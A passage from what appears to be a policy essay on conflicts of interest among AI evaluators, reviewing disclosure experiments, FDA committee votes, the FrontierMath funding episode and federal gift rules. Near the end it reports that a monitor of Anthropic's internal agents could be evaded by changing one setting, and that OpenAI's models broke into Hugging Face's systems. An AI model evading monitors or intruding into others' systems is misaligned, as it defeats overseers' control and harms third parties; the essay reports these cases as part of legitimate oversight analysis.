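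Listeners earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the truth and 50 cents less for each further 50 cents of error, down to nothing. One group of advisers earned money on the same scale for their listener's accuracy. The other advisers had a conflict of interest because they earned more when their listener guessed too high, from $1 for a guess 50 cents to $1 too high up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 too high. Some of their listeners saw a note in large bold type, just under the adviser's suggestion, saying that the adviser's pay depended on a high guess. The others learned nothing about the adviser's pay. All advisers also recorded a private estimate, with a bonus for accuracy, so the researchers could compare their advice with what they believed.

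| Average | Adviser gains from accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Listener's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of listener's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Listener's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

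Advisers with a hidden conflict exaggerated by $3.32 compared with their private estimates, and those with a disclosed conflict by $7.10. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) later studied two explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. Advisers may exaggerate strategically because they expect listeners to discount their advice. They may also feel morally licensed to mislead people who have been warned.

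When the conflict was disclosed, advisers suggested $24.16 on average. Listeners whose advisers gained from accuracy guessed $14.21 on average, so a listener who heard $24.16 would have had to subtract $9.95 to cancel the effect of the conflict. Listeners subtracted $6.02 on average, which left their guesses $3.93 too high by that standard. They discounted advice more when the conflict was disclosed than when it was hidden, but the extra discount was smaller than the advisers' extra exaggeration and could have been due to chance.

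The experiment is awkward to interpret because nearly everyone undervalued the coins. The jars held $18.16 on average, and the inflated advice happened to bring the average guess close to that. Listeners who saw the disclosure still did worse, because their guesses for individual jars were further off. But a listener who discounted the advice could easily move away from the right answer with no way of knowing it.

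Cain tried to avoid this problem in a second experiment, in which 261 people either gave advice on or estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each listener kept the same adviser for four rounds, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average, while those with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137 and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $255,394. Sunita Sah repeated the house experiment in 2019 and also found that disclosure made the advice more biased. Like Cain and colleagues, she found that it had little or no effect on how accurately listeners guessed or how much they discounted the advice, but when she combined the two studies, listeners earned less with disclosure. The evidence that disclosure can make advisers worse is therefore stronger than the evidence about how it affects listeners.

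AI evaluators differ from these advisers, who knew exactly how much a misleading answer would earn them. An evaluator with a free account is unlikely to inflate a score on purpose to offset the discount she expects from readers. Moral licensing seems more plausible, since she might check a favourable result less thoroughly once she has declared her interest. Her readers face almost the same difficulty as the people who relied on the advisers. They often cannot see the model's answers, and nobody can tell them how many points to subtract for a free account.

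### Pressure to follow the advice

Disclosure can also put pressure on people who have understood it. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain recruited members of the public in Pittsburgh to choose between two dice games with different prizes. In an earlier test, 98% of people had preferred game A. The advisers, who were also members of the public, won a prize only if the chooser picked game B. Some advisers had to write "it is in my interest that you choose die B" on the form they handed over. The choosers could see all the prizes and decided in front of the adviser.

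When advisers recommended the worse game and kept quiet about their interest, 53% of choosers took it. When advisers disclosed their interest, 81% did, although these choosers trusted the advice less. They said they wanted to help the adviser and felt uncomfortable refusing. In a version with a top prize of $50 instead of $20, disclosure raised the share who followed the bad advice from 36% to 82%.

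Sah and colleagues found that the pressure to follow the advice depended on how people learned of the conflict and whether the adviser was present when they chose. When the adviser disclosed the interest, 84% of people complied, compared with 52% when the experimenters disclosed it. In another version, 88% of choosers followed the bad advice in front of an adviser who had disclosed an interest, but only 50% stuck with it once the adviser had left and they could change their minds.

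Someone who reads a published evaluation alone will probably feel little of this pressure. An official who meets the evaluator every month might feel more, especially if rejecting a report would seem like accusing a colleague of bias. The results suggest that the official could take the simple precaution of getting the disclosure in writing from the evaluator's employer and deciding after the meeting.

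### Reviewers who saw the authors' conflicts

Peer reviewers are a better comparison for readers of AI evaluations, because they judge technical work in private and at their own pace. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* from June 2014 to January 2018, with 838 reviewers and 1,480 real manuscripts. For each manuscript, the researchers sent the authors' disclosures to some reviewers and withheld them from others.

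The disclosures made no detectable difference to reviewers' scores. Reviewers who received them gave an average overall score of 2.74 out of 5, compared with 2.70 from those who did not. For papers whose authors reported a conflict, reviewers who were told about it were, if anything, slightly kinder, giving an average of 2.96 compared with 2.85. The margin of error for that difference ran from a drop of 0.05 to a rise of 0.26. Editors at the journal had said in earlier research that it would typically take a difference of 0.4 to change their decision on a paper.

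Inattention does not seem to explain the result, since 78% of those who received the disclosures remembered seeing them. Reviewers also tended to agree that they knew what effect, if any, the information should have on their evaluation, with an average rating of 3.93 on a five-point scale. They were less confident that the typical reviewer knew this, at 3.19, much as the volunteers in the lawsuit experiments trusted themselves more than the other side.

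It is harder to show that the reviewers were wrong, because nobody knows what scores the conflicted papers deserved. The journal also counted many kinds of support as a conflict, including government grants, which a reviewer might sensibly ignore. Only 115 of the 525 conflicted papers disclosed money from a commercial company. Disclosure made almost no difference to their scores either, but the group was too small to rule out a modest effect. The journal also gave reviewers no guidance on what to do about a conflict, as John and colleagues point out, so reviewers had to decide for themselves whether to ask for a second statistician, for example, or look harder at the methods.

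Disclosure may have benefits that review scores cannot measure. Editors might use it to choose an extra reviewer, and researchers can use it to study whole fields, as the Cochrane reviewers did with industry funding. An AI evaluation group could use its staff's disclosures to decide whose grading to check, even if its readers skip them.

### When disclosure makes advisers more careful

The advisers in the coin experiment could not refuse their conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, tested what happens when advisers can. An adviser knew how many dots in a grid of 900 were filled in, and the person she advised could see only nine of them. When advisers had to accept a payment scheme that rewarded overestimates, disclosure again made their advice less accurate. It was on average 92 dots too high with disclosure and 29 without.

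In the next experiment, 101 new advisers chose between earning $5 if the other person's estimate was accurate and $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. Without disclosure, 63% chose the $10 option, which gave them a conflict of interest. When they knew they would have to disclose their choice, 33% did. With disclosure, the advice was on average 8 dots too high instead of 62, and the share of people who estimated correctly rose from 14% to 35%. Most advisers who turned the conflict down gave ethical reasons. A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, produced a similar drop, from 39% to 16%. When disclosure was optional, all the advisers who had refused the conflict chose to say so.

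These results are encouraging for stakes that an evaluator can avoid. If she must publish her shareholdings and consulting fees, she may give them up to avoid embarrassment. The results are much less encouraging about personal use, because few evaluators will give up the leading models just to declare that they don't use them. Free access falls in between, because a public list of benefits might persuade an organisation to pay for the tokens it uses outside testing.

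Professional norms also seem to matter. In later experiments, Sah found that disclosure usually reduced bias among professional financial and medical advisers, whose norms often put the client first. Among volunteers playing an adviser, disclosure tended to reduce bias in medical settings but increase it in financial ones, where they expected advisers to be selfish. She suggests that disclosure reminds people of the norms they associate with the role.

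AI evaluators probably resemble the professionals more than the students with the coin jars. METR's disclosure of an evaluator's job talks suggests that at least part of the field takes such norms seriously. But evaluation is a young occupation, its members have no licence to lose, and some of its norms favour good relations with the companies. If disclosure works by reminding evaluators of their norms, its effect will depend on which norms they recall.

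In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy also used coin jars, but their advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make a conflict worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition may be a weaker safeguard in AI evaluation, where the client is often the developer and a reputation for leniency might help an evaluator win business.

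Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are generally sceptical of laboratory results that favour disclosure. They think disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. A related objection applies to the dot experiments, where advisers chose between an honest scheme and one that plainly paid them to mislead. A developer's offer of free credits looks much more innocent, so an evaluator may see no reason to refuse it.

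### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing leading models. OpenAI had commissioned its 300 core problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owned these problems and had access to them and their solutions, apart from a planned holdout set.

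The public did not know this. The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper did not mention OpenAI's support. Ars Technica told its readers in November that the problems were unpublished so that AI companies could not train on them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know either. They had signed confidentiality agreements and followed rules to prevent leaks, such as not discussing the problems by email. Epoch had told some of them that an AI company was paying, but not which one.

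On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had scored about 25% on FrontierMath. A fifth version of the paper appeared the same day and thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", but did not mention that OpenAI had access to the answers. That access became widely known only in January 2025, after a post on the discussion site LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained about the secrecy. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the group had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

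Besiroglu wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data until around the launch of o3. Epoch AI later gave a somewhat different account, saying that it had needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it requested before the November announcement and received before the o3 launch, but that the agreement had never stopped it from telling contributors an AI company was sponsoring their work. By that account, Epoch could have told all the contributors about the sponsorship from the beginning.

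None of this shows that o3's score was false. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the result was genuine. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that Glazer also said Epoch could not vouch for the result until it had tested the model on the holdout set, which Epoch was still developing. Commenters on LessWrong pointed out that a ban on training would not stop OpenAI from using the problems to compare experimental models and keep the best ones, which could also raise its scores.

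With earlier disclosure, mathematicians who wanted to help outsiders measure dangerous progress, but not help OpenAI achieve it, could have refused to take part. Journalists could have avoided telling readers that the companies had no access to the answers. Anyone comparing o3 with a rival model could have considered that only OpenAI had the problems, and waited for the holdout result before relying on the score.

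With the holdout, readers don't have to guess how large the bias is. Epoch planned to give OpenAI the questions but not the solutions to 50 problems. If o3 scored 25% on the other problems and almost nothing on these, readers would have good reason to distrust the higher figure. A score of 25% on 50 problems has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the holdout can reveal only a large discrepancy, but it still gives readers far more information about the bias than the listeners in the coin experiment had.

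Epoch also promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they start, and to publish such arrangements without being asked. It contacted existing contributors individually. OpenAI kept ownership of the problems and commissioned a harder set, so Epoch changed its disclosure more than its dependence on OpenAI.

### A line that nearly every author could write

Epoch's disclosure was useful because it distinguished one company from its competitors and pointed to a test that could settle the doubt. Disclosing that "the author uses this model daily" does neither if nearly every author could say the same.

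As an invented example, suppose that 19 out of 20 evaluators use the model they are testing every day, and that daily use leads them to score it 10 points too generously out of 100. A reader who knew these numbers would expect an average of 9.5 points of leniency before reading any disclosure, so a disclosure of daily use would raise her estimate by only half a point. A statement that the evaluator never uses the model would lower it by 9.5 points, but only one evaluator in 20 could make that statement. Real readers are even worse off, because nobody has measured how much daily use affects scores.

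People who rely on a judgment may also ignore the warning. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students answered factual questions after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students were told that the suggestion came from someone who wanted their answers to be too high or too low. Others were told that the person "may have been" trying to influence them, or that the number was random. In all these groups, students' answers shifted towards the suggestion, and the wording of the warning made no significant difference.

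Disclosure might even make some readers trust the author more. Sah and two colleagues showed about 450 men a video of a surgeon discussing treatments for prostate cancer. When the surgeon admitted a bias towards surgery, 74% of the men chose surgery, compared with 65% when he did not. Men who heard the admission also rated his expertise more highly. A reader who learns that an author uses a model daily could likewise take this as a sign of expertise. Even if she is right, the disclosure would have made her less cautious about the author's stake.

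A disclosure about use is more helpful when it gives the reader something to check. If an author says that the model under test drafted the summary of its own failures, a reader can compare the summary with the test results to see whether it understates the failures.

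## What is lost when people with a stake are excluded?

If readers cannot correct for an evaluator's declared stake, her organisation could choose somebody without one. The loss would depend on how many such people exist and how much they know. Defenders of conflicted experts say that the people who understand AI systems best all use them, and that many have worked for the companies that make them. Critics answer that organisations exaggerate the shortage of experts without a stake and use it as an excuse for not looking.

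The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced the same argument for more than 20 years. It asks committees of outside experts whether to approve particular drugs, and drug companies hire many of the same experts as consultants and researchers. McComas (2005) and two co-authors call this the "shared pool" dilemma. The watchdog group POGO (2011) told the FDA it was unsurprising that experts with conflicts argued for looser rules. Unlike the AI field, the FDA has committees that vote in public, so researchers have been able to check what conflicted members did and who might have replaced them.

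### Would the votes have changed?

Lurie, Almeida and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, recalculated FDA drug committee votes without the members who had conflicts. They read the transcripts of 221 meetings that 16 committees held from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant declared a financial conflict. The researchers could analyse a yes-or-no vote on a particular drug at 76 meetings, and 43 of these included a voter with a conflict.

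Without the conflicted voters, the margin would have been less favourable to the drug at 31 of the 43 meetings, more favourable at eight and unchanged at four. The typical shift at those 31 meetings was three votes, but no result would have changed. Many of the votes were lopsided (34 of the 76 were unanimous), and a shift of three votes can change the result only when the vote is close.

By one calculation, FDA panels would have reached the same verdicts without the votes of members who had conflicts of interest. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*, the agency's supporters took this as proof that its conflict rules were working. Supporters of exclusion can use the result too, since the panels did not need those votes. But the calculation assumes that everyone else would have voted the same way in these members' absence, so it can't show what the discussion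 would have lost without them or how far they had persuaded their colleagues.

A well-known meeting in 2005, shortly after the study period, went differently. The panel considered the heart risks of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Advisers who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for advisers without conflicts. If the conflicted advisers had not voted, the panel would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

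Lurie and colleagues also compared members at the same meeting. Those with any conflict were about 10% more likely to vote for the drug than those without. Oddly, the clearest link was with ties to a competitor of the company whose drug was under review. Members with these ties cast 36 votes in favour, compared with about 30 in a simulation where they voted like their unconflicted colleagues. A tie to any drug company may indicate a generally favourable view of the industry, or the FDA may have screened out the worst ties to the company under review. Only 11 meetings were suitable for studying ties to that company, too few to settle the matter.

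Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analyzed a far larger set of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only financial tie was to the company under review were more likely to vote in its favor than members with no ties (odds ratio 1.49). For members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone, the odds ratio was 4.97. If a member with no ties had a 50% chance of voting for the drug, the chances for these two groups would be about 60% and 83%.

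Members with ties to both the company and its competitors had an odds ratio of 1.16 compared with members without ties, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. Perhaps someone who works for several companies has less reason to please any one of them. As with the sponsored meals, companies may also choose people who already admire the drug, in which case excluding them would remove an opinion more than a bias. Still, the finding is a reason to worry less about an AI evaluator who divides her work among four developers' models than about one tied to a single developer.

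All these studies cover only the people the FDA allowed to vote. In *Testimony of Peter Lurie, MD, MPH*, Lurie (2024) told the agency that, in his experience, it had recused more members for conflicts than it had let in with waivers. He compared studying only the members with waivers to judging a sieve by what slips through it. The people with the largest stakes were probably among those recused, so the modest effects in the voting studies do not show that the FDA could safely have let everyone vote.

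### Tighter rules and empty seats

In 2007 Congress capped the number of conflict-of-interest waivers the FDA could grant each year, and the FDA reduced the size of the financial interests it was willing to overlook. While the FDA was tightening its rules, about 30% of its more than 600 advisory committee seats were empty, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet (*Advisory Committee Vacancies Remain High As FDA Revs Up Search*). The vacancy rate was still 24% in fiscal year 2012 (Pink Sheet, *Conflict of Interest Reform*). Drug companies complained that the restrictions made it hard to find qualified experts, and Congress removed the caps that year.

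The caps themselves are very unlikely to have caused the vacancies. Susan Wood, a former FDA official, and Jillian Mador found that the agency had never reached the caps, according to Medical Xpress' *Conflict-of-interest restrictions needed to ensure strong FDA review, analysis suggests* (2013). They also found no sign that the restrictions had reduced the FDA's productivity. The stricter limits on financial interests may still have put off candidates, or discouraged officials from nominating anyone who would need a waiver.

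Advisory committee vacancies fell across the FDA after the caps ended, but Pink Sheet's *CDER Advisory Panel Vacancies Remain High As Overall FDA Rates Improve* (2014) reported that they stayed high on the drug committees, where industry ties cause the most trouble. The FDA had also started a new recruitment effort, which may explain some of the improvement on other committees.

People had other reasons to decline a seat. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed 12 former committee members for its report *FDA Advisory Committees* (2008). More than half thought the time commitment put people off, and more than half thought the financial disclosure forms did. An organisation that manages conflicts instead of excluding people still needs disclosure forms, so it may also lose some recruits.

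### Looking for replacements

The FDA paid a consultancy to find out whether it could replace its advisers who had conflicts of interest. In *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees*, Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta (2007) scored 124 committee members on an index of their years of experience, publications and citations by other researchers. The 32 members with conflict-of-interest waivers averaged 0.40, and the other 92 averaged 0.31. All else equal, that gap would amount to about 260 more publications or nearly 14 more years of experience.

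This supports the claim that excluding people with ties removes some of the best-qualified experts, if publications are a fair measure of what a committee needs. But among members with waivers, those with larger financial interests were no more expert than those with smaller ones. The FDA could therefore have excluded the members with the largest stakes without disproportionately losing its most distinguished advisers.

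Ackerley and colleagues then looked for people who could replace 17 advisers with waivers. They found 70 candidates in about 88 hours. The candidates' average score was 0.54, well above that of the members with waivers. The FDA searched the candidates' published articles and found that 30 had stated they had no conflicts. In principle, that was enough to fill the seats in every field except pharmacology.

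The FDA ran the same search on the 17 advisers, all known to need waivers, and found that three had also stated in print that they had no conflicts. If conflicted candidates got through the search at the same rate, about nine of the 30 would have had a conflict, leaving 21. Nobody asked the candidates whether they would serve. Ackerley and colleagues concluded that a panel without conflicts was "speculative" and would be slow and expensive to recruit. The Center for Science in the Public Interest's *Despite Official Spin, Report Shows FDA Can Easily Find Experts Without Conflicts* argued the opposite from the same data.

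The critics have the stronger argument, though not by as much as their title suggests. Two weeks of one person's time is worth spending to get better advice on drugs that millions of people may take. But experts without conflicts really were scarce in some specialties, even if scarcity was mostly an excuse in others. Five of the seven biostatisticians and ten of the 16 neurologists had declared no conflicts, compared with one of seven pharmacologists and one of six endocrinologists.

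The GAO thought the FDA could have found more people by approaching universities, retired experts, statisticians and epidemiologists. Staff had considered word of mouth their best recruitment method, but it mainly reached colleagues of people already involved. A drug industry spokesman told the GAO that he would question the expertise of anyone with few or no potential conflicts. One FDA official objected to retired experts on the practical ground that people who had been out of work for more than two years usually did not know the current technology; two years would be a very long time to be away from AI.

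The GAO also recorded a consumer advocate's argument that doctors on the committees tend to favour approval because they want more treatments to offer their patients. This applies directly to people who oversee AI they use, since a programmer can want a good coding tool to stay available without being paid to want it. The advocate offered no data, but the remedy of turning to statisticians was sensible, because they have no patients waiting for the drug and can read a trial at least as well as doctors can.

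A panel of statisticians would miss other things, though. In 2005 an FDA committee considered whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar could harm the heart. Its only cardiologist was absent, partly because of a conflict of interest, and the committee backed the drug. A few weeks later the cardiologist Steven Nissen and two colleagues published an analysis linking the drug to heart attacks, strokes and deaths, and its makers eventually abandoned it. A cardiologist might not have changed the vote, but the FDA could have invited another of the country's thousands of cardiologists for the day. The recusal left the committee without that expertise because nobody had arranged a replacement.

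### The pool of AI evaluators

The 2007 law also requires the FDA to report each year how many committee seats are vacant, how many nominations it received and how many nominees were willing to serve. Nobody seems to publish similar figures for AI evaluators, or to have counted how many used to work for the companies they evaluate. The evidence that the pool of evaluators is small is how much each of them has to cover.

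*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first two times outsiders worked inside leading AI companies. In March 2026, METR sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A shortage of people can therefore make an evaluation more dependent on AI, and excluding everyone who uses AI would make the shortage worse.

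Demand for evaluators is also about to grow. Besides the annual audits in Illinois, Kalkar and colleagues list a Connecticut pilot programme that can select up to five verification organisations and a bill in Congress that would require large developers to be assessed every six months. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be present in the companies continuously and to report at least quarterly.

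The overlap with company staff is hard to measure, but METR, for example, has hired from both Anthropic and OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains one of the most detailed proposals for outside audits. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI until 2024, so a rule against past ties would have excluded him from the kind of audit he helped to design.

Charnock and colleagues consider a blanket exclusion of people with past connections to a leading developer "both impractical and undesirable", because so few people have the relevant expertise. They prefer disclosing and managing conflicts in proportion to their seriousness. They also suggest rotating evaluators and making them wait before taking a job with a company they have assessed or one of its competitors, though they accept that the wait could make recruitment harder.

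Such a ban would fairly clearly be impractical in 2026. The argument that it would also be undesirable has to show that people with ties know something others could not soon learn. The Anthropic pilot offers some evidence of this. METR said that some of the weaknesses it found would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific technical knowledge of the company's systems. One monitor covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, so an agent could avoid it by changing a single setting. But the METR evaluator found such weaknesses during a three-week visit, which suggests that good access can supply much of the knowledge a former employee would bring.

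The argument applies to past jobs but not to shares, which evaluators can sell without losing their expertise. An evaluator could also stop using AI, but she would lose some of what makes her useful.

The pool can also grow. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme for auditors, and partnerships or subcontracting where one organisation lacks a particular skill. The FDA's experience suggests that people in a small field should look beyond their acquaintances before declaring a shortage. If evaluators hire mostly through friends and former colleagues, most of the candidates will probably have ties.

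### Whether use builds skill

The best direct evidence that using AI makes people better at judging it comes from a 2025 study by Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer. They paid people to read non-fiction articles and decide whether a person or an AI model had written each one. People who rarely used language models did little better than guessing. Five people who often used them for writing did much better, although nobody had trained them for the task. Their majority verdict was wrong about only one of 300 articles, which was better than most of the automatic detectors the researchers tried. It stayed accurate even when the researchers had paraphrased the AI text to disguise it.

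The frequent users noticed words that models overuse and subtler qualities such as formality and a lack of originality. The articles came from both OpenAI and Anthropic models, so the skill was not limited to one company's product. If the same is true of safety testing, an organisation could have someone who mainly uses one developer's model evaluate another developer's model without losing much of the benefit of that person's experience.

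The study did not assign people to use AI, so it cannot prove that use created the skill. People who write or edit for a living may both use chatbots more and notice more about prose. There were also only five frequent users. Still, they did so much better than the people who rarely used AI that a rule excluding frequent users would have removed the best judges available for this task.

Someone who can recognise a model's writing may still be unable to judge whether the model is safe. METR's programmers had plenty of experience with AI tools and still believed the tools had saved them time when the tools had slowed them down. The two findings are compatible, because reading thousands of paragraphs by a model teaches someone what its paragraphs look like, but finishing a task with AI does not show her how long the task would have taken without it. Use probably helps people notice things, such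 as an evasive answer or a suspicious shortcut in a long transcript, much more than it helps them make estimates that need a comparison. No published experiment seems to have tested whether heavy users find more safety failures than light users.

### Knowing, weighing and deciding

A rule that excludes everyone with a stake applies equally to three jobs that need different amounts of experience with the product. Testers have to know the system well enough to make it fail. Reviewers judge how serious the results are. Someone then decides whether the developer may release the model or must change it.

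Testers would lose the most from a ban on users, because they need to spend many hours using the model. A tester who has never given a coding agent a long task will not know where it tends to cut corners. However, she can get this experience at work, through an account her employer controls, without also using the product to run her own affairs. Long private use may make her quicker by making her more familiar with the model, but that familiarity does not require her to depend on it.

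The group that weighs the evidence needs several kinds of expertise, as the FDA's committees do. A statistician can tell whether a test had enough trials, and a biologist can tell whether a model's advice would work in a laboratory. Neither has to be a regular user, as long as someone in the group is and can explain what the transcripts show. People without ties are easier to find in some of these disciplines, so it should be possible to keep users in a minority.

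Bringing in members of the public would not necessarily remove the stakes. Lurie and colleagues found at least 32 occasions when patient groups addressed FDA committees after taking money from a company the outcome might affect. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA has paid less attention to such ties than to its scientists' ties. A group that speaks for AI users could have similar funding.

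Of the people overseeing an AI model, the one who makes the decision has the least need to use it. She has to understand the report, question the people who wrote it and accept responsibility for the result. An afternoon's demonstration would give her a reasonable sense of what the model can do. If she depends heavily on the model, a deputy could usually decide instead with no loss of technical knowledge, because that knowledge is in the report.

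Excluding advisers who have a stake achieves little if the person they advise has the same stake. FDA advisory committees only make recommendations, which the agency followed in most cases between 2010 and 2021, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*. When the agency and a committee disagreed, the agency was more often the one favouring approval. It also consulted fewer committees over time. An AI regulator could likewise appoint a panel with no conflicts of interest and then overrule it or stop consulting it.

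Small evaluation groups will find it hard to separate the job of running tests from the job of judging the results. When METR sent one person to Anthropic, that person had to choose the attacks, carry them out and make the first judgment of how much the results mattered. A colleague elsewhere can review that judgment, but only if the organisation can spare someone who understands the work.

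## What a rule on personal use could look like

An evaluation group that keeps AI users on its team still has to decide what to ask of them. No evaluator or agency seems to have published a rule on everyday use of the product it is testing, so the graded rule below is a proposal that nobody has adopted or tried. Most of it comes from American rules on gifts, impartiality and product reviews, which already distinguish ordinary customers from favoured ones.

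### Gifts and public discounts

US federal employees generally may not accept gifts from companies that their agency regulates or does business with. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions*, a gift includes any discount, favour or service with monetary value, except for discounts open to the public or to all government employees and anything the employee buys at market value.

An official who uses the free version of a chatbot, or pays the same $20 a month as other subscribers, has received no gift. If the developer gave a premium account only to the dozen officials who review its models, that would be a gift. Judge Logan made a similar distinction between a personal benefit and a saving on gas that a judge shared with the public.

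Market value means what a member of the public would expect to pay. In the regulations' example, a manufacturer offers an inspector a pair of shoes that cost $17 to make and sell for $100, and the gift is valued at $100. By the same reasoning, free tokens would not count as trivial just because they cost the developer little to supply. An unreleased model has no public price, but the regulations let employees estimate market value from similar items, so they could use the price of the developer's most similar released model.

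An official also cannot get around the rule by having the company give the gift to her brother or to a charity she names. But the gift rules have one large gap for AI, because they exclude anything the government secures under contract. If her agency buys ChatGPT Enterprise at the price of $1 per agency, an official who uses it has received no gift that she must refuse or report, even if she comes to depend on it.

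### The federal test of impartiality

An official who pays full price for a product can still become attached to it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Personal and business relationships* (2025) deals with ties of this broader kind. Its test is whether a reasonable person who knew the relevant facts would question the employee's impartiality in a matter involving specific parties.

The question arises when the employee has a "covered relationship" with one of the parties. She has one with close relatives, with the employer of her spouse, parent or child, and with anyone she worked for in the past year. She also has one with a company if their business relationship involves "other than a routine consumer transaction". A chatbot subscription is a routine consumer transaction, but a negotiated contract to run her own company's software on the model is not. In one official example, an employee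 has offered to buy a restaurant from a property developer who is bidding to lease offices to the government. She should not evaluate his bid or a competitor's.

The regulations state that their list of relationships is not complete. In another of their examples, an official tests a jet engine made by a division that her lifelong best friend runs. Friendship is not a covered relationship, but she could reasonably conclude that she should step aside. Reliance on a model is not on the list either, but an evaluator who would need three months to replace the model she is testing could raise her case in the same way.

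An ethics official can let the employee take part despite the doubts. The official considers, among other things, how much discretion she has, how sensitive the matter is, how hard it would be to reassign, and whether changing her duties would help. A new employee of the Securities and Exchange Commission probably should not investigate her former brokerage firm for insider trading, but she might review one of its routine filings. A tax auditor whose child joins the company near the end of a long audit might finish it, because she alone knows the case and others will review her work.

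An evaluation group could copy two further provisions from the regulations. Under the first, an employee's reputation for honesty is "not a relevant consideration", which is the point Chief Justice Taft made about honourable mayors. Under the second, an employee who has permission to take part may not later withdraw over the same circumstances. In AI evaluation, that would stop someone from using a conflict of interest that had already been cleared as a reason to withdraw when the results become awkward.

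The test covers cases, contracts and licences but not general rulemaking, as the CDC's *Impartiality in Performing Official Duties* explains. An official who depends on one chatbot can therefore help write rules for every chatbot, although those rules may affect her more than a decision about a single model would. Her supervisor may still give the work to someone else, according to a note in the Code of Federal Regulations.

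### Buying the product, and declaring the free one

Consumer Reports' *Research & Testing* describes the strictest practice among product reviewers. The American nonprofit accepts no samples and sends staff or anonymous shoppers to pay full retail price for the products it tests. It expects to spend more than $30 million in a year on testing, rating and reviewing over 10,000 products and services, or about $3,000 for each.

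Buying a product anonymously avoids a gift and also prevents the manufacturer from sending a specially prepared unit. An AI evaluator could likewise open some accounts under another name and check whether the public gets the same model the developer supplied for testing. This works only after release, and many of the most important evaluations take place before then.

Consumer Reports also invites roughly 3 million members a year to report on the reliability of products they own and their satisfaction with them, and combines their answers with its laboratory results. Its independence has limits too, because it sells data subscriptions to manufacturers and other customers.

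The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, tells bloggers that they don't need to disclose anything about a product they paid for or a free sample that a shop gives all its customers. A reviewer who receives free knives from manufacturers hoping for a review should say so, even if she has no obligation to review them and feels unbiased, because knowing this might change how much weight her audience gives the review.

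Several of the FTC's answers closely fit free model access. A steady supply of small gifts can matter when a single gift would not, because it may suggest that the reviewer expects more in return for praise. Someone who borrows a car for a month should disclose the loan even though she has to return the car. A reviewer paid by one brand should disclose the payment even when she is criticising a rival brand.

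The FTC also advises putting the disclosure where readers will see it. A reviewer who has declared a relationship in eight earlier posts should declare it again in the ninth, because some readers will have missed the others. By that standard, METR's statement about free tokens belongs in each report on a company that supplied them, as well as on its general page. The FTC's guidance concerns endorsements made for advertisers, so it would not normally bind an evaluator, but repeating one sentence takes very little effort.

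### What the agencies have published

Governments tend to treat their own use of AI as a security question. In June 2026, a member of parliament asked which chatbots the Department for Business and Trade allowed. A minister replied that it provided tools such as Microsoft Copilot that met the appropriate security standards, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Business and Trade* (2026). That reply addresses concerns about leaks but not about bias.

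The UK's AI Security Institute does not appear to have published a policy on staff use of the models it assesses. It does disclose that its chief technology officer led a team at OpenAI and that some of its technical staff came from industry. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became the institute's chair in June 2023. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, records that he sold his holdings in Anthropic and three other AI companies. He received the June 2023 price, so he gained nothing from events after his appointment. He also agreed to withdraw from purchasing decisions about companies in which he had an interest.

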